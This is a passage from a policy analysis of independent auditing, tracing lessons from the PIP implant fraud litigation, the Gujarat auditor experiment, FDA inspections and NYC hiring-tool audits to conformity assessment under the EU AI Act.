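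The European Commission blames part of the problem on notified bodies' practices. In the reasons for its 2026 regulation on their procedures, it says they set timelines without a clear rationale, quote prices that manufacturers can't rely on, and handle renewals inconsistently. When a certificate expires, some review a few documents, while others repeat almost the entire original assessment. The Commission says these differences particularly disadvantage small companies, and that the delays affect innovation and patients' health.

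The regulation also limits how renewal applications are reviewed, starting with certificates that expire on or after 25 November 2027. A notified body will have 90 days to review the application and 20 more to decide. It must not repeat the original assessment. For a product certificate, it will mainly examine a list of changes to the device, recent safety reports and updates to the risk analysis, all supplied by the manufacturer. It can ask for more only where it needs specific information to finish its review.

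This should save honest companies a lot of time. But a manufacturer that has secretly changed a material, as PIP did, will leave it off the list of changes. Repeating the full assessment would not have exposed PIP, because its file described NuSil's gel. TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system in October 2002, March 2004 and December 2007 without discovering the fraud. The shorter procedure therefore weakens protection against fraud only a little, as long as the audits between renewals are good. At renewal, the body must still verify the results of those audits, including the unannounced ones.

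Auditing bodies will have to include the typical cost of unannounced audits in their quotations. Manufacturers should welcome this, because they can otherwise be billed unexpectedly for those visits. The requirement could also make a body that visits more often than the law requires look expensive next to its competitors.

The Commission's separate proposal to abolish the five-year limit on certificates would go further. It can become law only if both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree. Supporters argue that renewing a certificate for an unchanged, well-understood device wastes the time of scarce reviewers. The risk is that abolishing the limit would also remove the deadline by which a manufacturer must satisfy the notified body to get a new certificate. To end a certificate with no expiry date, the notified body would have to act against its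 own client by withdrawing it.

### The Schmitt ruling

Schmitt had her PIP implants removed in 2012 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. PIP was bankrupt, so suing the manufacturer was pointless. German courts rejected her claim twice. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the 1993 directive required of a notified body.

The directive required notified bodies to inspect the manufacturer's premises and to return periodically, but it said only that they "may" make unannounced visits and carry out tests. The judges concluded from this wording that TÜV had no general duty to arrive unannounced, examine implants or read business records.

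Several parties argued that all these measures were optional and that notified bodies should have broad discretion. The judges accepted that the bodies needed some discretion, given the expertise the law demanded of them. But the directive also required a notified body to satisfy itself that the manufacturer followed the approved quality system, and to suspend or withdraw a certificate if the product no longer met the requirements. Those duties would be a "dead letter" if a body could ignore evidence of a problem. A notified body therefore had to be alert, and once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its duties.

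The second part of the ruling dealt with compensation. The judges held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use medical devices, which contradicted the German appeal court. But they held that the directive gave patients no right to damages. It contained no rules on a notified body's liability, and the judges did not think that requiring these bodies to carry liability insurance was enough to create any. They left compensation to national law, provided that national courts did not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

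Verbruggen and van Leeuwen find this distinction "somewhat artificial", because it gives notified bodies a duty to protect patients without giving patients a right under EU law to enforce it. The Court of Justice relied on an earlier case, *Paul*, in which bank customers could not use EU law to claim damages from a financial supervisor. The legal scholar Norbert Reich had argued that *Paul* should not apply, because the banking law aimed to create a single licence for banks, whereas the device law named patient protection as an objective. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the court in the PIP case, had also rejected the comparison.

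For auditors, the bigger gap is that the judges did not explain what counts as evidence. A body that makes only announced visits and has no general duty to test anything may never find evidence. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how TÜV could have learned of the fraud under such a rule, other than from public sources.

### Germany rejects the claim

The Bundesgerichtshof ruled against Schmitt in its final judgment in June 2017. On the facts she had put forward, the judges could not find that TÜV knew or should have known about PIP's gel before she received her implants in December 2008. They therefore held that TÜV had not breached its duty, and they did not need to decide whether a breach would have entitled her to damages.

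The first German court noted that she had not shown that her implants contained industrial silicone, although they could have been tested after removal. It also held that the risk of a rupture was not in itself an injury.

Notified bodies could still be held liable in Germany after the 2017 ruling. In February 2020, in a health insurer's claim against TÜV, the Bundesgerichtshof accepted that the device rules protect patients and that a notified body can be liable to them for breaking those rules. It sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg to examine TÜV's conduct.

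### What French courts found in PIP's books

French courts changed position several times. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen cover the cases up to 2017, and the judgments and press reports discussed below cover the later ones.

| Date | Court | Was TÜV at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Yes |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | No, reversing Toulon |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, second group of claimants | Yes |
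| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, the highest civil court | Cancelled the 2015 ruling and ordered a new hearing |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Apparently not |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, second group | Yes |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court, first group | Yes, from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Yes, but lower courts must reconsider the dates |

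Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that TÜV had to pay €5.8 million after the first Toulon judgment while it waited for its appeal. TÜV then won that appeal. The entry for Versailles relies on TÜV's lawyer, who complained that the Paris ruling contradicted the Versailles one, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable par la cour d'appel* (2021). In a separate criminal case, France's highest court confirmed the convictions of PIP's executives and recognised TÜV as a victim of their fraud, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018). That doesn't settle the civil claims, because TÜV could have been careless even though PIP's executives deceived it.

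The strongest evidence against TÜV is in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, one of four judgments the court gave on 25 May 2023. Criminal investigators had found that PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain the gel. Assuming an average of 300 g each, those implants would have needed six tonnes of it.

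PIP had removed its purchases of industrial gel from the purchasing database, but the investigators found that it had not falsified the figures for NuSil's gel. This finding contradicts Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's account of forged invoices. The French courts could draw on the criminal investigation, so their version is probably more reliable. If it is right, the fraud was much easier to catch than the earlier accounts suggest, because an auditor could have exposed the gap by comparing two numbers from PIP's own books, without writing to NuSil.

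TÜV's auditors told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit, and they had examined PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The Cour de cassation agreed with the Aix court that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. The courts found that such a visit would have revealed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. They added that TÜV could have confirmed its suspicions by asking NuSil how much it had delivered.

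TÜV replied that the comparison was far from simple because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP bought, including seven other silicone gels from NuSil, then count the matching implants and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that nobody does this without a specific reason to suspect the gel. This argument has some force for a year in which purchases were low, but it is weak for 2004, when PIP bought none of the gel. PIP would have needed about six tonnes of leftover gel, even though its purchases had already been falling for two years.

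The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), from the same day, adds other warning signs. TÜV's auditors had repeatedly found significant problems with PIP's sterilisation and with how it handled complaints and reports of harm. At one point they could not check its complaints database. TÜV pointed out that it had examined only samples of records, that PIP had corrected each problem, and that some findings were as minor as poorly labelled cardboard boxes. The judges agreed with the Paris court that sampling and follow-up did not excuse TÜV from noticing how the problems had accumulated.

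The Paris court also criticised TÜV's French subsidiary, whose auditors took part in nearly all the audits. The auditors played down the problems they found and recommended keeping the certificate. The subsidiary had done business with PIP since 1997, gradually grown closer to it, and helped set the fee that PIP paid to the notified body. Critics of the system worry about this kind of commercial pressure, although the judgment doesn't establish that the fee influenced any particular finding.

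The remaining dispute is mostly about when TÜV's liability began. The Aix court made TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, although it found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Paris court started the period in September 2006, although it knew about the missing purchases in 2004. The Cour de cassation found both positions contradictory and sent these questions to the appeal court in Lyon. Its reasoning points to the audit of 24–26 November 2004 as the natural starting date, which would leave women who received implants earlier without a claim against TÜV.

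Individual payments have been modest. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay more than 13,000 women €3,000 each as a first instalment, at least €39 million in total. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes a later ruling that awarded 13 women an average of €16,555. The Cour de cassation also accepted claims for anxiety. It accepted claims by women outside the EU because users elsewhere also rely on the CE marking.

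French lawyers still describe a certifier's liability in terms of what it could have noticed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) refers to circumstances that could have enabled the certifier to detect the defect, and cites two Cour de cassation rulings from 2024.

### Why the two countries disagreed

Under German law, a patient who bases her claim on a broken safety rule must show that the rule exists to protect people like her, and the lower courts thought the device rules were not meant to protect patients. French law has no such test, and anyone harmed by another's fault can claim, even if that fault is a failure to perform a contract with somebody else.

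This explains the early rulings better than the final ones. After *Schmitt*, German and French courts applied the same European duty to be alert but disagreed about what TÜV could have known. The German case reached the Court of Justice on the basis that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French courts had testimony from TÜV's own auditors that they had checked purchasing, and figures showing what those checks could have found. Schmitt was one patient with a €40,000 claim, while thousands of claimants in France could share the cost of a long case built on a criminal investigation. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen predicted in 2017 that differences in facts and standards of proof might lead French judges to a different result.

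### Does liability make auditors more careful?

The argument for liability is that manufacturers pay for the audit but patients suffer if it is bad, so an auditor who might have to compensate patients has a reason to consider their interests. Nobody has the figures needed to judge whether that reason is strong enough.

Suppose a notified body has 260 clients and spends €2,000 a year on each, or €520,000 in total, to compare materials with output. Suppose also that a fraud on PIP's scale begins once in every 5,000 client-years and would cost the body €39 million in damages, half of which the comparison would avoid. Without the comparison, the body would expect to lose about €2 million a year in damages. The comparison would reduce that by about €1 million, which is more than it costs. If such frauds were ten times rarer, the reduction would be only about €100,000, and the body would be better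 off financially taking the risk.

Long delays before liability weaken the incentive further. TÜV's auditors missed the absent purchases in November 2004, and no French appeal court held TÜV liable until 2021. By then, the people who had planned the audits may well have retired or changed jobs. Insurance also spreads the cost of liability, although an insurer can raise premiums or insist on better checks.

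A duty that begins only when the auditor has evidence can give auditors a reason not to look. The French courts used TÜV's own audit findings, and its auditors' statements that they had checked purchasing, to show what it should have known. An auditor who had written less down would have been harder to sue. The 2017 regulation removes much of this problem by requiring reconciliation and unannounced visits, so a body that skips them breaks a rule even if it had no suspicions. The regulation does not cover compensation, so patients still depend on national law for that.

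Verbruggen and van Leeuwen support liability mainly for a different reason: private organisations with public power should answer to the people they affect. They place *Schmitt* in a series with two other cases. In *Fra.bo*, the Court of Justice applied the rules on free movement of goods to a private German certifier whose approval a manufacturer needed in practice to sell its pipe fittings there. In *James Elliott*, it decided that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private organisations write them. *Schmitt* added a duty of care towards the users of certified products.

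They welcome this trend but think private certification may lose its appeal to industry and lawmakers if it becomes as heavily regulated as the public system it replaced. They also doubt how much it can achieve against fraud. In their view, certification was never designed to detect fraud and mostly depends on companies' willingness to follow the rules, and announced inspections alone would be very unlikely to expose a company like PIP. The purchasing figures that later emerged in France make that last claim less convincing, since the evidence was available during the announced audits and the auditors failed to act on it.

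## Do audits of process make products safer?

The PIP lawsuits established what one notified body overlooked at one company. To find out whether audits generally make products safer, researchers need many audited companies and an independent measure of the harm those companies do, and few industries have both. The strongest experiment studied factory pollution in India. Its auditors measured smoke and waste water rather than assessing quality systems, so it shows only what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit.

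### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. For the plants in this experiment, a private audit firm makes three visits a year, for about a day each. Normally the plant chooses and pays the firm. The rules contain safeguards much like Europe's. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for filing false reports.

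Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one at a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a reformed scheme, in which the researchers picked the plants' auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well the two sets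 of readings matched. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over the limit. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

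| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at the plants under the reformed system. This largely rules out the explanation that the reform attracted more honest firms.

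Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

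The reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because honest reports put the worst plants at risk of severe penalties but made little difference to the rest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

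The experiment tested all four changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

The engineers re-performed the auditor's work, and their visits were informative because two people who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. But two honest auditors who ask an AI developer's staff how they choose test prompts could easily reach different conclusions. A bonus for accuracy would be much harder to apply to that kind of audit, except for parts with a checkable answer, such as the number of test runs in a log.

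### Auditors who know the company

Factory audits for clothing and electronics brands are closer to process audits, because the auditors inspect workplaces and compare them with a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had less training or experience, when the team had visited that supplier before, and when the team was all male.

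These auditors were not assigned at random, so some of the differences may come from the factories rather than the auditors. A supplier that volunteers to pay may have less to hide, and one that auditors have already visited may have fixed its problems. The finding on payment is more convincing because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment. But recording more violations doesn't necessarily improve a factory. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, say it is unclear whether the structures that companies set up to protect their reputations can raise labour standards, and look for the conditions in which they do.

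The most relevant study for medical devices is *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017), which followed the industry for seven years. It found that a plant's previous inspection predicted its estimated recall hazard, the rate at which recalls occur at a given time. This is good evidence that inspectors can recognise a plant whose products are more likely to fail.

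The prediction became unreliable when the investigator had been to the plant before. According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, a trade press report on the study, the recall hazard rises 21% when the same investigator inspects a company a second time and 57% after a third inspection. For a plant that would otherwise have a 10% chance of a recall in a given year, those increases would raise the chance to about 12% and 15%.

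The larger figure is based on less data. Of the 4,767 inspections Ball and colleagues counted, 1,570 were repeat visits by the same investigator, but only 285 were third or later visits. The FDA may also send investigators back to plants it is already worried about, which would make an investigator's familiarity with a plant look more harmful than it is.

These investigators worked for the US government and were not paid by manufacturers. If familiarity weakened their inspections, changing who pays auditors would not be enough to prevent the problem. Europe's three-year limit for lead auditors still allows three annual audits, and the American figures look worst after three.

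Even an auditor with no history at a company can be inconsistent. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, a study of food-safety inspections, links inspection biases to how managers schedule inspectors' work. An auditing firm could reduce such biases by scheduling its visits differently, without changing its relationship with the client.

The recall study also doesn't establish whether inspections make products safer, because inspections can predict recalls without preventing any. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare inspected plants with similar uninspected ones, and regulators rarely leave makers of risky devices uninspected for the sake of a study. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety too, because a careful manufacturer may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

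### When to regulate management

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out a theory of when it makes sense to regulate how a company manages risk. They compare three options. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, which works if companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all. It can limit an outcome, such as emissions, if it can measure that outcome at a reasonable cost. If companies vary widely and outcomes are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer suggest requiring each company to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them.

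Food safety is one of their examples. A regulator can't test every chicken for bacteria, and factories are laid out differently, so it requires each factory to identify the steps where contamination could happen and monitor them. This approach seems to suit frontier AI too, since developers work in different ways and the most serious harms are too rare to count. However, a regulator that can't measure the outcome will also struggle to tell a good safety plan from a bad one.

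Fourteen American states introduced such rules for toxic chemicals. Plants had to review their production and set goals and procedures for reducing risk, but the states did not dictate the methods or the result. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, estimated the rules' effect by comparing these states with the others, and found that plants covered by the rules reduced their reported toxic releases more.

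*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of state and federal pollution-prevention programmes, also found "strong evidence" that these programmes can affect pollution. Both results suggest that making a company examine its own process can change how much it pollutes, even without a limit on emissions.

The weakness of this evidence is that plants reported their own releases. According to a working paper on the same programmes, closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant can reduce its reported pollution by using fewer chemicals or by measuring them less carefully. The false readings in Gujarat are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, although these came from hired auditors in a different country.

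Research on quality-system certificates has a similar gap. ISO 9001 is the general standard for quality systems, and the medical device standard ISO 13485 grew out of it. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business afterwards.

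But companies choose whether to seek a certificate. A well-run company with plenty of orders is more likely to spend money on one and also more likely to survive. Matching companies by size or industry removes only the differences recorded in the data, which may not include ambition or good management. Survival also doesn't show that a company's products are safe, since PIP stayed in business for 19 years.

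*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* examines worker injuries in 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. A 1% rise in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% fall in its injury rate. If that relationship held for large changes, a country with twice as many certificates would have an injury rate about 3% lower, which is a small difference. The link was stronger where workers had weaker legal protection. National averages can't show whether the certified companies were the ones with fewer injuries. More trade with demanding foreign customers, for example, could lead to both more certificates and safer factories.

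### Making work auditable

Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* that auditors increasingly check an organisation's own system of control instead of the work itself. Even if its auditors are careful and independent, the organisation then has a reason to build a system that is easy to audit, with written procedures, signatures and performance figures, whether or not these make the work good.

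Power describes two ways this can go wrong. Staff may keep the audit separate from their real work, so that one person maintains the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may change the work, as people spend more time on what auditors can count. An AI developer could respond to audits by running more standard tests that produce a neat record and dropping open-ended experiments in which a researcher spends a week trying to make the model misbehave.

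His argument is hard to test because successful and empty audits both produce a tidy file. The recall study counts against the strongest version of it, since inspections that only rewarded good paperwork probably wouldn't predict which devices fail. But inspections did not predict failures when investigators returned to plants they had inspected before. The plants may have learned what those investigators liked to see, or the investigators may have become more trusting.

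### The FDA's attempt to approve the company

In 2017 the FDA began testing whether it could evaluate software makers instead of fully examining each of their products. Developers update medical software far more often than manufacturers redesign hip implants, and the agency's legal framework for devices dates from 1976. Under the proposal, a company that proved its "culture of quality and organizational excellence" would get a shorter review for each new product, or possibly no review for low-risk ones, and would share data on how its products performed after sale.

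The agency called its assessment of a company an excellence appraisal. Its staff interviewed engineers, security specialists and managers, and examined areas such as risk management, testing and control of software changes. They collected 250 possible measures of performance and sorted them into nine categories, including defects, complaints, security and rollbacks, in which a company withdraws an update and restores the previous version.

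According to the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), appraisers learned more from measures that tracked a company's performance over time than from its written procedures alone. An auditor of an AI developer could apply this by reading the testing policy and also asking how many problems the developer's tests found last year and how long each took to fix.

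The appraisers also had trouble passing on what they had learned. When staff applied the method to old applications, reviewers could work with either a one-line statement that the company had qualified or a detailed account of the appraisal. A short summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not taken part in the appraisal. The first appraisals had no preset criteria, and the agency admits that the results were too vague to support its decisions.

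The legal problems were worse. A federal law on paperwork requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more people or organisations, so the pilot had only nine participants. It could formally use the new approach only in the FDA's De Novo route, for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and few devices were available. Any special conditions it set for a participant's product would also have applied to equivalent products from companies outside the pilot. It also couldn't make participants provide information that the law didn't already require.

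The agency ended the pilot in September 2022 and said it would need new legislation to go further. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes at least one expert who had warned early on that the FDA lacked the legal authority and who felt vindicated.

Legal reasons only partly explain why the pilot failed. The FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of a product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such reviews were particularly valuable for new or high-risk ones. Even for low-risk software, it was not ready to say which products could do without a review of their own. It still thought appraisals could shorten product reviews by covering once what is true of all a company's products.

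The FDA started from the premise that consistent, rigorous development processes result in safe and effective software, and Kim and colleagues adopt a similar premise for AI. The pilot did not test this premise. Its trials compared two ways of reaching a decision about a product. They were not designed to test whether companies with better appraisals went on to harm fewer patients, and could hardly have done so with nine companies and few devices.

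### Auditing only the outcome

New York City requires audits of results rather than process for software that employers use to screen job applicants. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required an independent audit of these tools every year, and employers must publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, but doesn't have to examine how it was built or tested.

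The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

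For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audits and 13 of the notices that applicants are supposed to receive. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output heavily enough, and the employer decides whether it does. Two companies can therefore use the same software, and only one of them may need an audit.

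Employers therefore have some control over which results become public. The students collected 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but Wright and colleagues also raise the possibility that some employers carried out audits and chose not to publish them, because a bad result could be used against them in a discrimination case. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

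For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 of the audits that did appear. They found missing demographic data, unclear ways of combining figures, and questionable use of test data in place of real applicants. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, so the old results were lost to anyone who had not saved a copy.

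Missing data can change the conclusion. Suppose another 20 women applied in the example with 100 men and 100 women, but they didn't state their sex and the tool rejected them all. The true selection rate for women is then 40 out of 120, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for missing data, they found that many tools that seemed to satisfy the four-fifths rule could violate it.

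Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute part of the problem to the city's rules, which leave auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

The city did little to make up for this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller of the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations,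 including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

New York's experience illustrates how much an outcome audit depends on decisions made before anyone calculates a score, such as which tools to include and whose data to count. An auditor would need to look at the employer's process to check those decisions. A law with a clear scope, a minimum ratio and a public register might have worked much better, so New York's experience is not a fair test of outcome audits in general.

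### From factories to AI developers

The findings about auditors are the most likely to apply to AI. Payment, training and familiarity affect auditors, and there is no obvious reason why those who audit language models would be less susceptible than factory inspectors. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that a package of better incentives can make auditors more honest. The evidence that inspecting a company's process makes its products safer is much weaker, though the recall and toxic-release studies both suggest that it does.

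The findings of those two studies depend on conditions that don't hold for AI developers. A device plant often makes the same product in much the same way for years, so an inspection in March can predict a recall in November. An AI developer may have changed its model, tests and staff by then. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down the worst polluters, and the plants that cleaned up were mostly in that group. An accurate audit of an AI developer may change little if nobody can or will act on it.

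There are also too few frontier developers for this kind of research. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and that process audits halve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 430 developer-years with audits and 430 without. With 12 developers, collecting that much data would take around 70 years.

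Researchers could learn much sooner whether audits make reported results more accurate. If developers' test reports were wrong as often as the audits in Gujarat, and a reform helped as much as the one there, independently repeating about 35 results with the reform and 35 without it would be enough to detect the improvement. The repeated results would have to be independent of each other, so they couldn't all come from one developer. The experiment would measure honesty about tests, not safety, but researchers could finish it before the models were obsolete.

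## What does the EU AI Act require to be inspected?

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to have a quality system and document its tests. For most of these systems, nobody outside the company has to check either before the system goes on sale. The exceptions are some biometric systems and AI in products that already need review by an outside inspector, called a notified body, including many medical devices. In July 2026, lawmakers decided that notified bodies must examine both the quality system and the data and tests for AI in such products. The European Commission had proposed keeping only the quality-system check.

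A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as software used in robot-assisted surgery, or because its developer intends it for one of eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers. A developer that concludes its system poses no significant risk, despite its use in one of these areas, must document its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The general-purpose models behind chatbots have separate rules.

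### What Article 17 covers

Suppose a company sells software that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, which the Act classes as high-risk, so the company needs a quality system. *Article 17*, the European Commission's online copy of the relevant article, lists 13 subjects the system must cover. Two of these, communication with authorities and resource management, have little to do with testing, but an auditor can ask many questions about the other 11.

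| Item | What the developer must have | What an auditor could ask the stadium company |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A compliance strategy, including how it manages changes | Who decides whether an update needs a new assessment? |
| (b), (c) | Procedures for design, design verification, development and quality control | Who reviewed the matching method before release? |
| (d) | Test and validation procedures before, during and after development, and their frequency | When did you last test for false alarms, and when is the next test due? |
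| (e) | Technical specifications, and other ways to comply where standards fall short | Why did you choose this limit for false alarms? |
| (f) | Procedures for collecting, labelling, filtering and storing data | Did you train the software on any of the test photographs? |
| (g) | A risk management system | Which groups did you expect the software to misidentify? |
| (h), (i) | Monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents | How do you find out that a steward stopped the wrong person? |
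| (k) | Record-keeping | May I see the results of every run? |
| (m) | A framework of responsibilities for managers and staff | Who can stop a release? |

Item (d) matters most for the validation process. It requires the company to record which tests it runs and how often, but sets no minimum number of tests or maximum rate of false alarms. Under the Act's rules on risk management, the company chooses its own measures and thresholds, but must do so before testing. This is the kind of regulation that Coglianese and Lazer describe, and it leaves the auditor to judge whether the company's threshold is strict enough.

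A developer that runs a test 20 times and reports the best score might argue that the other 19 runs are not "relevant" records under item (k). Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, more specifically requires test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. An auditor can use that rule to demand records of the other runs, but only after finding out that they took place.

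If EU financial law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank meets most of the Act's quality system requirements by following those rules. It must still meet the Act's requirements for risk management, monitoring and incident reporting, but its test procedures for credit-scoring software fall under governance rules that lawmakers didn't write with AI testing in mind.

Small companies may meet some of these requirements in a simplified way. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and is often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this option from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts they may simplify. These companies can also use a shorter form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept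 it. Simplification makes sense for start-ups that can't afford a compliance department, but a small company's mistakes can still affect many people, since a company with 30 employees can sell face recognition to as many stadiums as one with 3,000. Lawmakers therefore insist that simplification must not lower the level of protection.

### Developers that check themselves

Under the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI, the developer does the whole conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality system against Article 17 and reads the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the legal requirements. It also confirms that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. According to VDE, a German testing organisation, no notified body is involved.

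This procedure can catch honest mistakes, such as forgetting to repeat a test after an update. It does not protect against a company like PIP, which would have approved itself. National authorities can investigate later, when the system is already in use.

The European Commission's *Article 43*, which still shows the 2024 wording, makes internal control the rule for seven of the eight sensitive areas, meaning that developers certify their own process. One of these areas includes software that sorts CVs. Its developer must control how it builds and tests the tool, but no outsider has to check this before sale. A company that also sold the tool in New York City would get an independent audit of its results there.

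The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without proposing a new law, though the European Parliament or the Council can block the change. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies, so a shortage of them is a legal reason to let companies keep checking themselves.

Biometrics is the only one of the eight areas where a notified body may be compulsory. The stadium company can choose between internal control and a notified body if it fully applies harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, for the requirements on the AI system itself. If neither exists, or the company applies them only in part, it needs a notified body. If the customer is a police force or an immigration authority, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

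The relevant standards are still in preparation, so the stadium company would need a notified body if the rules applied today. Once the standards are ready, it could follow them and assess itself. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce the number of outside inspections.

### What the notified body examines

If the stadium company needs or chooses a notified body, it follows the procedure in Annex VII, which resembles the one for medical devices. The company submits its quality system documents, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. The notified body decides whether the quality system meets Article 17. It also reviews the technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements.

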